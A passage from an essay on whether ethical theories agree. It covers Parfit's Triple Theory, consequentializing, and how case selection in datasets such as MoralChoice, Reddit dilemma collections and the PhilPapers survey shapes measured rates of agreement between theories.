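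Parfit then generalises. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, sets out the steps:

1. Everyone has reasons to want the outcomes that are best from an impartial point of view.
2. No one's other reasons decisively outweigh these.
3. So everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and Parfit argues that no other principles pass this test.
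4. These are the principles of rule consequentialism, so the Kantian and the rule consequentialist accept the same ones.
5. They are probably also the principles that no one could reasonably reject, which brings in the contractualist.

Parfit (2017) explains in *Responses* that he had to revise two of the theories to get this result. Kant asked what each person could will to be a universal law, and applied the question to the policy on which the person acts. Parfit instead asks what everyone could will, and ignores the policy. An egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward acts on a bad policy, but his act isn't wrong. Parfit also thinks Scanlon should have let smaller complaints add up. If doctors could give either one person 20 more years of life or 1,000 people five more years each, Parfit says the thousand could reasonably object to a principle that favoured the one, since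 together they would lose 5,000 years.

The second step has attracted the most direct criticism. In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Otsuka (2009) disputes the claim that people choosing principles would have no decisive reason to insist on prohibitions against harming. Suppose a principle would make things go best but would sometimes allow harming one person for the sake of several. If the person harmed has decisive reason to want a prohibition, not everyone could rationally will the principle, and the derivation fails. Hooker, himself a defender of rule consequentialism, argues in *Must Kantian Contractualism and Rule-consequentialism Converge?* (2014) that there is little realistic prospect of the convergence Parfit describes.

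Susan Wolf, one of four philosophers whose commentaries appear in *On What Matters*, thinks that morality has no single supreme principle and that autonomy and welfare both matter and sometimes compete. Kitcher, in *The Lure of the Peak*, takes up her suggestion that there may be no single peak, only a range that goes on indefinitely. Wolf also objects that Parfit loses the Kantian idea of respect for autonomy, which rules out treating people in ways they don't actually consent to, even if they could rationally consent. Parfit replies that he can add a principle giving everyone rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. That would bring his verdicts closer to Wolf's. But unless he can derive this principle from his original one, he has accepted something like her claim that morality has more than one foundation.

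Other critics question whether Parfit's versions of the theories are ones that their defenders accept. According to Baumann, philosophers from all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresents their view. In his review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Mark Schroeder objects that the argument relies on a principle that Kantians needn't hold and on background assumptions that they reject. He compares it with Henry Sidgwick's nineteenth-century argument that common-sense morality leads to utilitarianism, which used only premises that its opponents already accepted. Gibbard, by contrast, thinks that Parfit succeeds and that none of the commentators in the book offers a truly Kantian alternative.

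Even if Parfit is right, the agreement holds only between the versions he recommends. The Triple Theory leaves out act utilitarianism. In the case of the doctors, a contractualist who keeps Scanlon's original view still disagrees with a rule consequentialist. Times Higher Education's *On What Matters, Volumes I and II* notes that Parfit accepts that the three parts may sometimes conflict but treats this only as a reason to keep revising them. If every conflict leads to another revision, it is hard to see what conflict would count against convergence.

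### Recasting a theory as a ranking of outcomes

Consequentialists have a quicker way to match a rival's verdicts, which philosophers call consequentializing. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Douglas Portmore describes how a consequentialist takes whatever a rival theory treats as relevant to right and wrong and uses it to rank outcomes. James Dreier gave the same method in 1993. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* matches an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

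A consequentialist ranking of outcomes that matches common sense has to give special weight to the agent's own lies. Portmore explains why with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one himself. According to common sense, he should keep it. But if everyone's broken promises count equally, two are worse than one, and he ought to break his. Consequentializers solve this by letting the ranking vary from person to person. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ranks the outcome in which he keeps his above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs.

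Theories need another device to account for permissions. Suppose you have a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and you own the last aspirin. Utilitarianism requires you to take it, though most people think you may give it away. Self/other utilitarianism ranks outcomes twice, by how good they are overall and by how good they are for everyone except you. It forbids an act only if some alternative is better on both rankings, so it lets you take the aspirin or give it away. It still doesn't let people favour themselves at others' expense. Schefflerian utilitarianism allows this by counting the agent's own well-being ten times over in the first ranking. It would still forbid Alice's dinner if the nets did more than ten times as much good as the meal did her, though it might permit the dinner with a multiplier of a thousand.

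A mechanical method also seems to turn almost any theory into a consequentialist one. For every possible choice, the outcomes of the acts that the original theory permits are ranked above the outcomes of those it forbids. The new theory then requires people to bring about a top-ranked outcome. According to Dreier's Extensional Equivalence Thesis, every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world.

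Brown argues that this goes too far. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds, from best to worst, and that an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a better world. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions:

- Its verdicts don't depend on who is choosing.
- It always permits at least one option.
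- If it permits x and forbids y when both are available, it never permits y when x is available.

Several familiar theories break one of these conditions. Abe's special responsibility for his own promises breaks the first. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can break the second. Satisficing consequentialism, despite its name, breaks the third. Suppose someone's options would produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being. Brown's satisficing rule requires at least 96, which is 80% of 120, so it permits the 100 and the 120 and forbids the 80. If the third option were worth 60 instead of 120, the requirement would drop to 80, and the rule would permit both the 100 and the 80. No single ranking can produce both results. If the 100 ranks above the 80, the 80 is wrong whenever the 100 is available, and if they rank equally, they are either both right or both wrong whenever both are available.

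Consequentializers have replies. Portmore is willing to rank outcomes separately for each agent, but Brown answers that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Dreier considers theories that sometimes forbid every option implausible, so he excludes them from his thesis. Martin Peterson includes them by allowing circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option has something above it. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a ranking. Brown thinks his result helps consequentialists, because a theory that could match any verdict would have no content.

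Brown's limits still leave researchers much freedom in constructing a consequentialist theory, and Portmore's looser rankings leave them more. A researcher who wanted consequentialism and deontology to agree in 100% of cases could take a deontological theory and build its consequentialist counterpart. Portmore also shows how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism, by saying that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Rates of agreement therefore exist only for particular versions of theories, not for whole families, and researchers should name the versions before they look at the verdicts.

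Counterparts also distort the average agreement between theories. Suppose there are three theories, and each pair agrees in 80% of cases. Adding a counterpart of one theory makes six pairs, five that agree in 80% of cases and one that always agrees, so the average rises to about 83%. The share of cases in which all the theories agree doesn't change, because the counterpart always gives the same verdict as the original. A vote among the theories would count that verdict twice.

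Dreier thinks that a theory and its counterpart are one theory in two notations, like a temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Baumann thinks they are two theories, because they explain the verdicts differently. If Baumann is right, even perfect agreement about verdicts would not help answer Kagan's question about foundations.

### Agreement that philosophers build in

Most philosophers adjust their theories to fit judgments about cases, though they don't build exact counterparts. The usual method is reflective equilibrium, in which a philosopher compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. John Stuart Mill distinguished higher from lower pleasures after critics called utilitarianism a doctrine fit for pigs. Tedesco (2011) says in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* that philosophers have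 developed various softened versions of consequentialism in response to the complaint that it is too demanding. Parfit says that if the Triple Theory conflicted too often with our intuitions, we could justifiably reject it.

This makes agreement about familiar cases much less surprising. If three people each draw a curve through the same ten points, the curves will agree at those points whatever they do elsewhere. McNaughton and Rawling report in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that Parfit treats convergence as encouraging evidence that he is on the right track. Parfit had himself identified the difficulty with this in his earlier criticism of John Rawls. Rawls considered a version of his contractualism that led to utilitarian conclusions, and preferred one that didn't. Parfit argued that if Rawls chose it because of his non-utilitarian beliefs, he could not use the theory to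 support those beliefs. Similarly, if philosophers keep only the theories that forbid breaking promises for slight gains, the theories' agreement adds little support to that judgment.

If the selection argument is right, heavily revised theories should agree more than unrevised ones, at least about familiar cases. The version table fits this prediction, since act utilitarianism and Kant agree in none of the five cases, and rule consequentialism and Ross agree in all of them. The table illustrates the prediction more than it tests it, because its rule consequentialist verdicts come from a version of the theory designed to stay close to common sense.

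The argument is weaker against some theories than others. Tedesco notes that some consequentialists accept the radical demands of their theory and refuse to soften it, so when it agrees with common sense about the drowning child, nobody has adjusted it to do so. A theory's simplicity also matters. A straight line that passes close to a hundred points is probably a useful guide to the next one, but a curve with a separate bend for each point isn't. Rule consequentialism is more like the line, because it applies one test to every rule. Schefflerian utilitarianism has a multiplier that someone could adjust until the theory permits Alice's dinner, and a mechanical counterpart has a separate adjustment for every case.

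Agreement between theories is useful to someone who has to act, even if the theories agree because they were built to fit people's judgments. But the rate of agreement in familiar cases may not hold in unfamiliar ones, where people have no firm judgments for the theories to fit.

In one of Parfit's examples, a society must choose between two energy policies, one of which would greatly lower the quality of life in future centuries. The choice would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so completely different people would live under each policy. No one who lived under the worse policy could complain that it had made her life worse, since she would never have existed under the other. Scanlon's original test depends on complaints of that kind, so it gives no objection to the worse policy. A rule consequentialist objects to that policy because its results are worse, so the two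 theories disagree here even though they agreed about the pond. Parfit restores the agreement by changing Scanlon's theory to let people reject a principle in such cases because it would make things go much worse.

After that change, we can't use the energy case to test whether the theories agree, because Parfit has already used it to make them agree. A fairer test would choose a version of each theory first, then apply those versions to cases that nobody had used to revise them.

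## Which cases and which options are put to the theories

Even after a researcher has fixed the version of each theory, the rate at which two theories agree depends on the population of cases. The rate for the choices a nurse makes in a year can differ from the rate for the scenarios in a dataset.

### Routine and hard cases

Suppose that 99% of people's choices are routine, and that two theories conflict in 1% of them. The other 1% of choices are hard, and the theories conflict in 40% of those. With these invented numbers, the overall rate of conflict is

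0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

Now suppose a researcher builds a dataset in which half the cases are routine and half are hard. The theories and their verdicts are the same as before, but she will report

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%

Her arithmetic is correct, but 20.5% is almost 15 times the rate at which people face conflicts. If she publishes the rates for routine and hard cases separately, a reader who knows how common each kind is in real life can calculate the 1.39%.

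A hard choice in this example is 40 times as likely as a routine one to produce a conflict, but routine choices are so common that they account for about 71% of all conflicts. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how often the theories conflict in routine choices. If they conflicted in 0.1% of routine choices instead of 1%, the overall rate would fall to 0.5%. Measuring a rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of routine cases, and few researchers want to write them.

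The rate of conflict between theories also depends on what counts as a choice. A driver who passes twenty pedestrians on her way to work could have hit any of them. If each pedestrian counts as a choice, the theories agree twenty times during the drive, and the rate drops towards zero. The rate is higher if only the choices she stops to think about count.

### Frequency or stakes

A rate based on frequency gives choosing a sandwich the same weight as deciding to switch off a ventilator. Researchers could instead weight each case by how much is at stake, which can reverse the answer. In the table below, pair A is the pair of theories from the example. Pair B is another invented pair, which conflicts more often than pair A in routine choices and less often in hard ones. The last column assumes that a hard choice matters 1,000 times as much as a routine one.

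| | Conflict in routine choices | Conflict in hard choices | Overall, by frequency | Overall, by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 1% | 40% | 1.39% | 36.5% |
| Pair B | 3% | 10% | 3.07% | 9.4% |

For the last column, each routine choice gets a weight of 1 and each hard choice a weight of 1,000, so the total weight is 0.99 + 10 = 10.99. Pair A's conflicts have a weight of 0.0099 + 4 = 4.0099, which is 36.5% of the total. Pair B conflicts about twice as often as pair A, but pair A conflicts almost four times as much as pair B when choices are weighted by stakes. A factor much smaller than 1,000 would also reverse the ranking, since a hard choice only has to count more than 6.6 times as much as a routine one.

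Weighting cases by frequency is better for someone who wonders how often she will have to choose between theories. Weighting them by stakes is more useful to a hospital that has one ethicist and must decide which decisions to send her. But the theories also disagree about stakes. An act utilitarian thinks a polite lie about dinner matters very little, while Kant thought every lie was a serious wrong. A researcher could measure stakes by something that seems neutral, such as the number of lives at risk, but that suits consequentialists better than Kantians.

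### Contrived dilemmas

Philosophers choose the cases in the trolley literature to make theories disagree. Philippa Foot published the original case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge version. In Thomson's version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander stops it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. Act utilitarianism requires the push, but Kantians forbid it because it uses the man as a means. With only two options, the theories conflict, and a hundred such cases would give a conflict rate close to 100%.

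Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Revisiting External Validity* that psychologists rely too heavily on cases like the trolley problem. A study has external validity if its results also hold outside the study. Bauman and colleagues found 65 original studies since 2000 that had used trolley problems, and they doubt that the results tell us much about ordinary moral judgment. One reason is that people find the cases funny. Bauman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates, and 63% reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge case, compared with 33% at a version in which the bystander only flips a switch. The events are also unlike anything most people will face, and students often refuse to believe that a man's body could stop a train.

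Bauman and colleagues worry most that people may think differently about cases they don't believe. People usually feel uncomfortable around those who reject their strong moral convictions. The researchers found no significant link between conviction and discomfort among participants who found the trolley cases unrealistic, but they did find one among the minority who thought the cases more realistic. They would keep the trade-offs but set them in decisions about product safety, layoffs or scarce medical resources.

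In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends fanciful cases as tools for philosophers. To find out whether a feature matters morally, a philosopher needs two cases that differ only in that feature, and such pairs are rare in real life. Trolleys run on rails, so the philosopher can ignore probability. Kauppinen adds that any credible theory gives plausible verdicts about ordinary cases, so philosophers have to look at extraordinary ones to find where theories differ.

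Kauppinen also discusses Edouard Machery's objection that people judge such cases unreliably because the cases separate features that normally go together. For example, violence usually does more harm than good, but in the footbridge case it does more good than harm. Kauppinen replies that philosophers can judge these cases competently when they know which principle a case is meant to test and can compare it with similar ones.

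Bauman and colleagues don't object to philosophers' use of thought experiments, so most of what they say is compatible with Kauppinen's defence. The laughter matters for measuring agreement between theories only if the verdicts are people's own judgements, because a researcher who finds the footbridge case funny can still work out that act utilitarianism requires the push.

But Kauppinen's defence is a reason not to use trolley cases to estimate how often theories agree. If philosophers choose extraordinary cases because the theories differ there, those cases show where the theories differ but are almost no evidence of how often they do. Kauppinen also overstates how well credible theories handle ordinary cases. Act utilitarianism forbids Alice's dinner, and most people find that implausible.

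### Scenarios written for a dataset

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) created the MoralChoice scenarios to survey 28 language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Each scenario describes a situation and offers two acts. They based all the scenarios on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing, not deceiving and keeping promises. They call 687 of the scenarios low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity, for a total of 1,367. (Their paper twice gives 1,767, apparently by mistake. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reuses the scenarios, gives 1,367.)

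For the low-ambiguity half, Scherrer and colleagues told GPT-4 to write scenarios in which one act followed a rule, the other broke it, and the better choice was obvious. They removed duplicates from the resulting 1,142 scenarios, and three paid annotators then judged whether one act in each was clearly preferable. The researchers dropped any scenario that failed a majority vote. In one remaining scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit her. In another, a surgeon can follow the guidelines or make a critical mistake, though people don't choose to make mistakes. Ethical theories will almost never conflict over options like these.

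For the high-ambiguity half, Scherrer and colleagues first wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each rule. They gave these as examples to an older OpenAI model and told it to write scenarios that made breaking the rule attractive. From 2,000 raw scenarios they removed duplicates, incoherent ones and any that seemed unambiguous. Annotators recorded which rules each act broke, but nobody asked them whether either act was clearly better, so the ambiguity of this half rests on the judgment of Scherrer and colleagues.

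MoralChoice is therefore nearly the same as the half-and-half dataset in the example above. If theories conflicted in 1% of the low-ambiguity scenarios and 40% of the high-ambiguity ones, the rate for all 1,367 would be 20.4%. That figure would reflect how many scenarios of each kind Scherrer and colleagues kept. An and Du added theory labels only to the high-ambiguity half, so their upper limit of 25% applies to cases that Scherrer and colleagues had already picked for being difficult.

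A scenario can seem ambiguous without making the theories conflict. In one high-ambiguity scenario, armed thugs surround a house and threaten to burn it down unless the owner hands over his valuables. He can hand them over or shoot all the thugs. People may well disagree about whether shooting is permissible, but every theory in the version table would probably let him hand over the valuables. In another, a student can write his own final paper or pay a friend to write it. Probably no plausible theory forbids him to write it himself.

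Small changes to a description can also change the verdicts, even when the two acts stay the same. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote scenarios from the high-ambiguity half in three ways and tested 20 of them on 132 people. Making the person affected a relative or someone else close, instead of a stranger, raised support for the rule-breaking act by about 12 percentage points. Vivid descriptions of suffering raised it by about 10 points, and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule by 8.

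A detail of a case can change one theory's verdict without changing another's. Sauter and Schirmer give the example of smuggling illegal medicine for a stranger or for one's own child. Act utilitarianism gives the same verdict in both cases if the medicine does the same good. A Ross-style pluralist might forbid smuggling for the stranger but permit it for the child, because parents have special duties to their children. Cases that involve only strangers therefore leave out one of the main things theories disagree about.

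### Disputes that people post online

Reddit's forum "Am I the Asshole" supplies cases that no researcher wrote. People describe a conflict with someone they know or have met, and other users say whether the poster was at fault (*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2026). An earlier dataset from the forum, Scruples, contains 32,000 of these dilemmas and 625,000 judgments. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) collects the small, messy dilemmas of daily life from the same forum and contrasts them with the clear, dramatic ones that capture the public imagination.

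The largest study is *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers downloaded 509,230 posts and kept the 369,161 with at least five comments. They sorted these into 29 types, and a post could belong to several. In the most common type, which appeared in 44% of posts, someone does something that a friend, partner or relative disapproves of. Broken promises appeared in 9%. More than 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, so the forum is a good source of the cases that a dataset about strangers lacks.

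The posters choose these cases because they are in doubt or because somebody is angry with them. Clearly acceptable acts, such as stopping for a pedestrian, are therefore missing. Yudkin and colleagues note that egregious harms are probably missing too, since people who commit them have little to ask. Theories rarely conflict about either kind of case, so leaving both out should raise the rate of conflict.

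Other omissions lower the rate of disagreement. People don't usually post about buying a chicken for dinner or spending £20 on themselves, because these acts rarely upset anybody, but act utilitarianism may still forbid them.

Yudkin and colleagues checked whether Reddit users were unusual by surveying 510 people who matched the US population on census characteristics. The common types of dilemma on the forum also tended to be common in the survey, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 29 types. This makes it less likely that the forum's users have unusual problems. But Yudkin and colleagues asked respondents for an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong, so the answers are not a representative sample of their choices.

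Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller set of posts in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which compares the moral judgments of people and language models. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because the models might have memorised the forum, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post in neutral language, then asked it three times whether each rewritten post came from "Am I the Asshole". They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never recognised. Posts that don't sound like the forum may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being less quarrelsome.

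Russo and colleagues also recorded commenters' agreement on each dilemma, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly over this range, so roughly a fifth divided commenters 60–40 or more closely. They suggest that people rely on moral advice most when opinions are divided. If so, a professional adviser will see more disputed cases than her clients meet on an average day.

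### Consensus among people

Consensus among commenters doesn't show that theories agree, because people can agree about a case over which theories conflict. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, with no further bad effects. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, so the consensus would be close to 1.0, but act utilitarianism requires the killing and Kantianism forbids it.

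People can also disagree when the theories don't conflict. In one post that Yudkin and colleagues discuss, the poster asks whether it was wrong to take other people's clothes out of the washing machine and not hang them up. Readers could easily disagree about whether the poster owed the owners this favour. But most theories would permit hanging up the clothes, which takes a few minutes and helps the owners. Many household disputes probably have a generous option of this kind. Readers may also disagree because they make different assumptions about the facts, such as whether the poster was in a hurry.

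Consensus and theoretical agreement are still likely to be correlated, so selecting cases by consensus changes the rate of conflict. Suppose two theories conflict over 50 of 1,000 cases, a rate of 5%, and people dispute 60% of the conflicts and 10% of the other cases. That makes 30 disputed conflicts and 95 other disputed cases. A researcher who drops every disputed case keeps 875 cases, of which 20 are conflicts, and reports a rate of 2.3%. One who keeps only the disputed cases reports 30 conflicts out of 125, or 24%. ETHICS leaves out the everyday scenarios that annotators disputed, while half of the scenarios in MoralChoice are meant to be difficult.

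### Reports from ordinary days

Researchers can sample ordinary life by interrupting people at random to ask what they have been doing. *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) used this method, called experience sampling, with 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants received five smartphone signals a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. After each signal, they reported whether they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9% included such an act.

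The random timing is much better than waiting for people to post about a quarrel, but the participants still decided what counted as moral. According to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), they came from Craigslist, Twitter and other sources, and were about three times as likely to report doing something moral as something immoral. They may have behaved well, or they may have overlooked or hidden their lapses.

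The questions also favoured clear cases. Participants classified each event as moral or immoral, so they had no obvious way to report an act they were unsure about. They also had no reason to mention a restaurant meal that only an act utilitarian would object to. Many of the events were things that other people had done, and the reports often included little information about what else those people could have done. A researcher who applied ethical theories to these reports would probably find a low rate of conflict, partly because doubtful and unnoticed choices were missing.

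Hofmann and colleagues' figure of 28.9% also depends on how they measured. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, people estimated that 21.5% of their interactions touched on morality, but researchers found moral content in only 4.7% of samples from recorded conversations and 2.2% of Facebook posts. If theories conflicted in a tenth of morally significant moments and nowhere else, the conflict rate would be 2.9% using Hofmann's figure and 0.47% using the recordings. Neither figure can be used to correct the other, because one counts hours of people's lives and the other counts snippets of conversation.

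Hofmann and colleagues' method could be adapted to measure conflict more directly. Participants could describe the last choice they made, whether or not it seemed to be a moral one, and list what else they could have done. The researcher would then have a random sample of choices, each with a set of options to evaluate under each theory.

### What the person could have done instead

Adding options to the footbridge case changes what people think of the push. A philosopher gave 468 undergraduates one of three versions, assigned at random, in which a pedestrian pushes the large man. In the usual version, the only alternative was to do nothing. The longest version had five options:

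- do nothing and let five people die;
- switch the trolley to a track where it kills four;
- switch it to a track where it kills three large men, whose bodies stop it;
- push a man who is holding another man, killing both;
- push one man, killing him.

41.8% of the students said the push was permissible when the case had two options, compared with more than 58% when it had five. Kauppinen describes a similar result for professional ethicists, who accepted the push more often after seeing a case with six options.

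One explanation, from Peter Unger, is that extra options make people concentrate on reducing harm. Another is that the option of killing two men by pushing makes killing one look better. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but neither gives a reason for the theories' verdicts to change. In both versions, act utilitarianism requires the push that kills one man, because it leads to the fewest deaths, and Kantians forbid it. If a researcher took her verdicts from the students' answers, the level of agreement she found would depend on how many options they were given.

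A different extra option would end the conflict. If the bystander could send the trolley down an empty track, every theory would permit that. Contrived dilemmas have to exclude every such option, and two-option datasets often exclude them by accident. In one MoralChoice scenario, a friend with a gambling addiction is about to squander all his money, and you can either let him gamble or freeze his account. Most people would try talking to him first. A dataset that leaves out talking, waiting and asking for help will usually overstate how often the theories conflict.

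Extra options can also create disagreement. Suppose a woman is thinking of spending £60 on a concert ticket, and a dataset lists two options, going and staying home. Every theory in the version table permits her to go, because she would enjoy it and nobody would suffer. If the dataset also lists staying home and donating the price of the ticket, act utilitarianism forbids her to go, because £60 buys bed nets for 24 children at the price in Alice's case. Ross-style pluralism, rule consequentialism and virtue ethics still permit it. As with Alice's dinner, this is a disagreement but not a cross-theory conflict, because every theory permits her to donate.

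Whether a dataset reflects the familiar complaint that act utilitarianism demands too much can therefore depend on whether its author lists donating as an option. A dataset might contain 1,000 everyday cases, in 300 of which people spend money on themselves. Act utilitarianism and pluralism might agree about the act in question in 970 cases, including all 300 of these. If the author adds "donate the money" as an option in those 300, the theories may agree in only 670. The rate of conflict stays the same as long as pluralism always permits the donation.

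Giving someone another choice can leave no option that every theory permits. Suppose the woman has promised to take her younger brother to the concert and pay for his ticket. If she can only take him or stay home, all the theories permit taking him. If she can also donate the money, act utilitarianism requires her to do so whenever the nets would do more good than the outing, even after counting her brother's disappointment and the damage to his trust. Kant's theory still requires her to keep the promise, and Ross's probably does too. The same conflict could arise whenever someone owes time or money to a particular person, as parents do to their children, and a stranger needs it more.

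Donating is a real option in most of these cases, whether or not the author mentions it. Act utilitarianism compares an act with everything else the person could do, so a short list of options can make the theory look more permissive than it is. No author can list everything, but a researcher could calculate the rates of agreement and conflict twice, with and without the option of donating.

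## Verdicts of people who hold different theories

One way to find out what a theory implies is to ask people who accept it. A philosopher who calls herself a consequentialist has presumably thought about consequentialism's implications, so her verdict on a case might indicate what the theory implies about it. The largest collection of such verdicts comes from a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing.

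### Who answered, and what they could choose

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take part in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and 1,785 (23%) responded. The invitations went to regular faculty in the philosophy departments of six English-speaking countries, and to philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Over half the respondents worked in the United States, and 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities.

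Philosophers who finish a long survey may differ from those who ignore it. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to match the gender and specialisms of the people they had invited. This lowered the share who would switch the trolley by three percentage points and the share who would push the man by one. They couldn't correct for traits they had no data on, such as an interest in trolley problems.

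Everyone answered 40 main questions, one of which was whether they favoured deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics. They could accept or lean towards a theory, choose more than one, or write in another answer.

| | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |

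A philosopher who chose two theories appears twice in the first column. About 39% of the deontologists also accepted another theory on the list, as did 30% of the consequentialists and 32% of the virtue ethicists. Contractualism wasn't on the list, so a follower of Scanlon had to choose deontology or write in an answer. Thirty-one people wrote in pluralism, and 23 wrote in particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles.

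These labels are informative but broad. Philosophers who accepted deontology also tended to accept a Kantian account of practical reason (a correlation of 0.5), but "deontology" covers both strict Kantians and threshold deontologists. Virtue ethics is even harder to define, because its supporters tended to reject the idea that morality rests on general principles (a correlation of −0.4). Many of them may not think they have a theory that anyone could use to derive a verdict.

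### Switching and pushing

Two of the main questions in the PhilPapers survey were about trolleys. In the first, a bystander can switch a trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. 63% of respondents would switch and 13% would not. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. 22% would push him and 56% would not. Most of the others were undecided, found the question too unclear or thought that it had no right answer.

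Both questions asked what one "ought" to do, which leaves no obvious answer for a philosopher who thinks the bystander may switch but doesn't have to. Nine people used the word "permissible" in answers they wrote themselves, and a few others wrote "either" or "both". More people with this view probably just chose "switch", in which case the 63% includes both people who think switching is required and people who think it is only permitted.

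Nine people wrote in "jump" as their answer to the footbridge question, presumably meaning that the bystander should throw himself off instead. Philosophers usually exclude this option by making the bystander too light to stop the trolley.

PhilPapers also shows how the same 1,401 philosophers answered both questions:

| | Accept switching | Don't accept switching |
|---|---|---|
| Accept pushing | 370 (26%) | 7 (0.5%) |
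| Don't accept pushing | 690 (49%) | 334 (24%) |

Act utilitarianism requires both acts, but only about a quarter of these philosophers accepted both. Almost half would switch but not push. That combination is easy to defend if using a man's body to stop a trolley is worse than redirecting a trolley towards him. Only seven would push but not switch. No familiar theory recommends that, so they may have answered by mistake.

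Two random respondents who both gave a clear answer had a 71% chance of agreeing about switching and a 60% chance of agreeing about pushing. The lowest possible chance is 50%, which occurs when respondents split evenly between two answers.

### Agreement within and between theories

In the footbridge figures, 230 of 482 consequentialists (48%) accepted pushing, compared with 14% of the philosophers who were not consequentialists, so being a consequentialist predicts the verdict. The correlation, which also takes into account how firmly people held each view, is 0.42. But the other 252 consequentialists, more than half, did not accept an act that the simplest version of their theory requires.

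In the other two groups, 11% of 499 philosophers and 16% of 529 accepted pushing. The group of 499 is probably the deontologists and the group of 529 the virtue ethicists, since virtue ethics was the more popular answer in the survey as a whole. Swapping the labels would hardly change the comparisons with consequentialists.

Consequentialists seem to have been much more united about switching. Of them, 89% accepted it, compared with about 70% of deontologists and about 70% of virtue ethicists.

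If a share p of one group accepts an act and a share q of another does, the chance that two random people, one from each group, agree is the same as the chance agreement used for kappa. It can also be written as

½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

For two people from the same group, p and q are equal. The survey figures then give these chances of agreement:

| | Pushing | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Two consequentialists | 50% | 80% |
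| Two deontologists | 80% | 57–58% |
| Two virtue ethicists | 73% | 57–58% |
| A consequentialist and a deontologist | 52% | 65–66% |
| A consequentialist and a virtue ethicist | 52% | 65–66% |
| A deontologist and a virtue ethicist | 77% | 58% |

On pushing, a consequentialist is slightly more likely to agree with a deontologist than with another consequentialist. This follows from the formula, because consequentialists divide almost evenly, so p − ½ is close to zero and they agree with any other group about half the time. On switching, deontologists are the divided group, so a deontologist is more likely to agree with a consequentialist than with another deontologist.

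In these figures, everyone who did not accept pushing counts as giving the same verdict, although the 252 consequentialists apparently include some who were undecided. The whole survey had 975 "don't push" answers and about 149 undecided ones. If the ratio of those answers is the same in each group, leaving out the undecided raises the share of consequentialists who would push to 51%. Two consequentialists still agree 50% of the time, and a consequentialist and a deontologist agree 49% of the time instead of 52%.

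### Why supporters are a poor stand-in for theories

Act utilitarianism and Kant's theory give opposite verdicts on the push, so their rate of agreement about it is zero. A researcher who estimated that rate from the verdicts of the theories' supporters would report 52%.

Part of the gap arises because the labels are broad. A rule consequentialist can refuse to push because a rule allowing people to push strangers off bridges would have bad results. Someone who accepts both consequentialism and deontology counts as a member of both groups, and the three groups in the footbridge figures have 1,510 members in total but contain only 1,327 people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 70% of consequentialists accept only consequentialism, and 60% of them would push. The other 30% also accept another theory, and 20% of them would push. The overall rate would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%,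 the same as in the survey. Those who accept only consequentialism would then agree with act utilitarianism more often than the group as a whole.

Supporters also make mistakes. A consequentialist might imagine the man surviving the fall, or the police arriving, even though the case excludes both.

Mistakes like these make theories that mostly agree look further apart. Suppose two theories agree in 95% of cases, and supporters of each report its verdict correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Where the theories agree, their supporters also agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Where the theories disagree, the supporters agree if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. Overall, they agree in

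0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 18% = 78.8% of cases.

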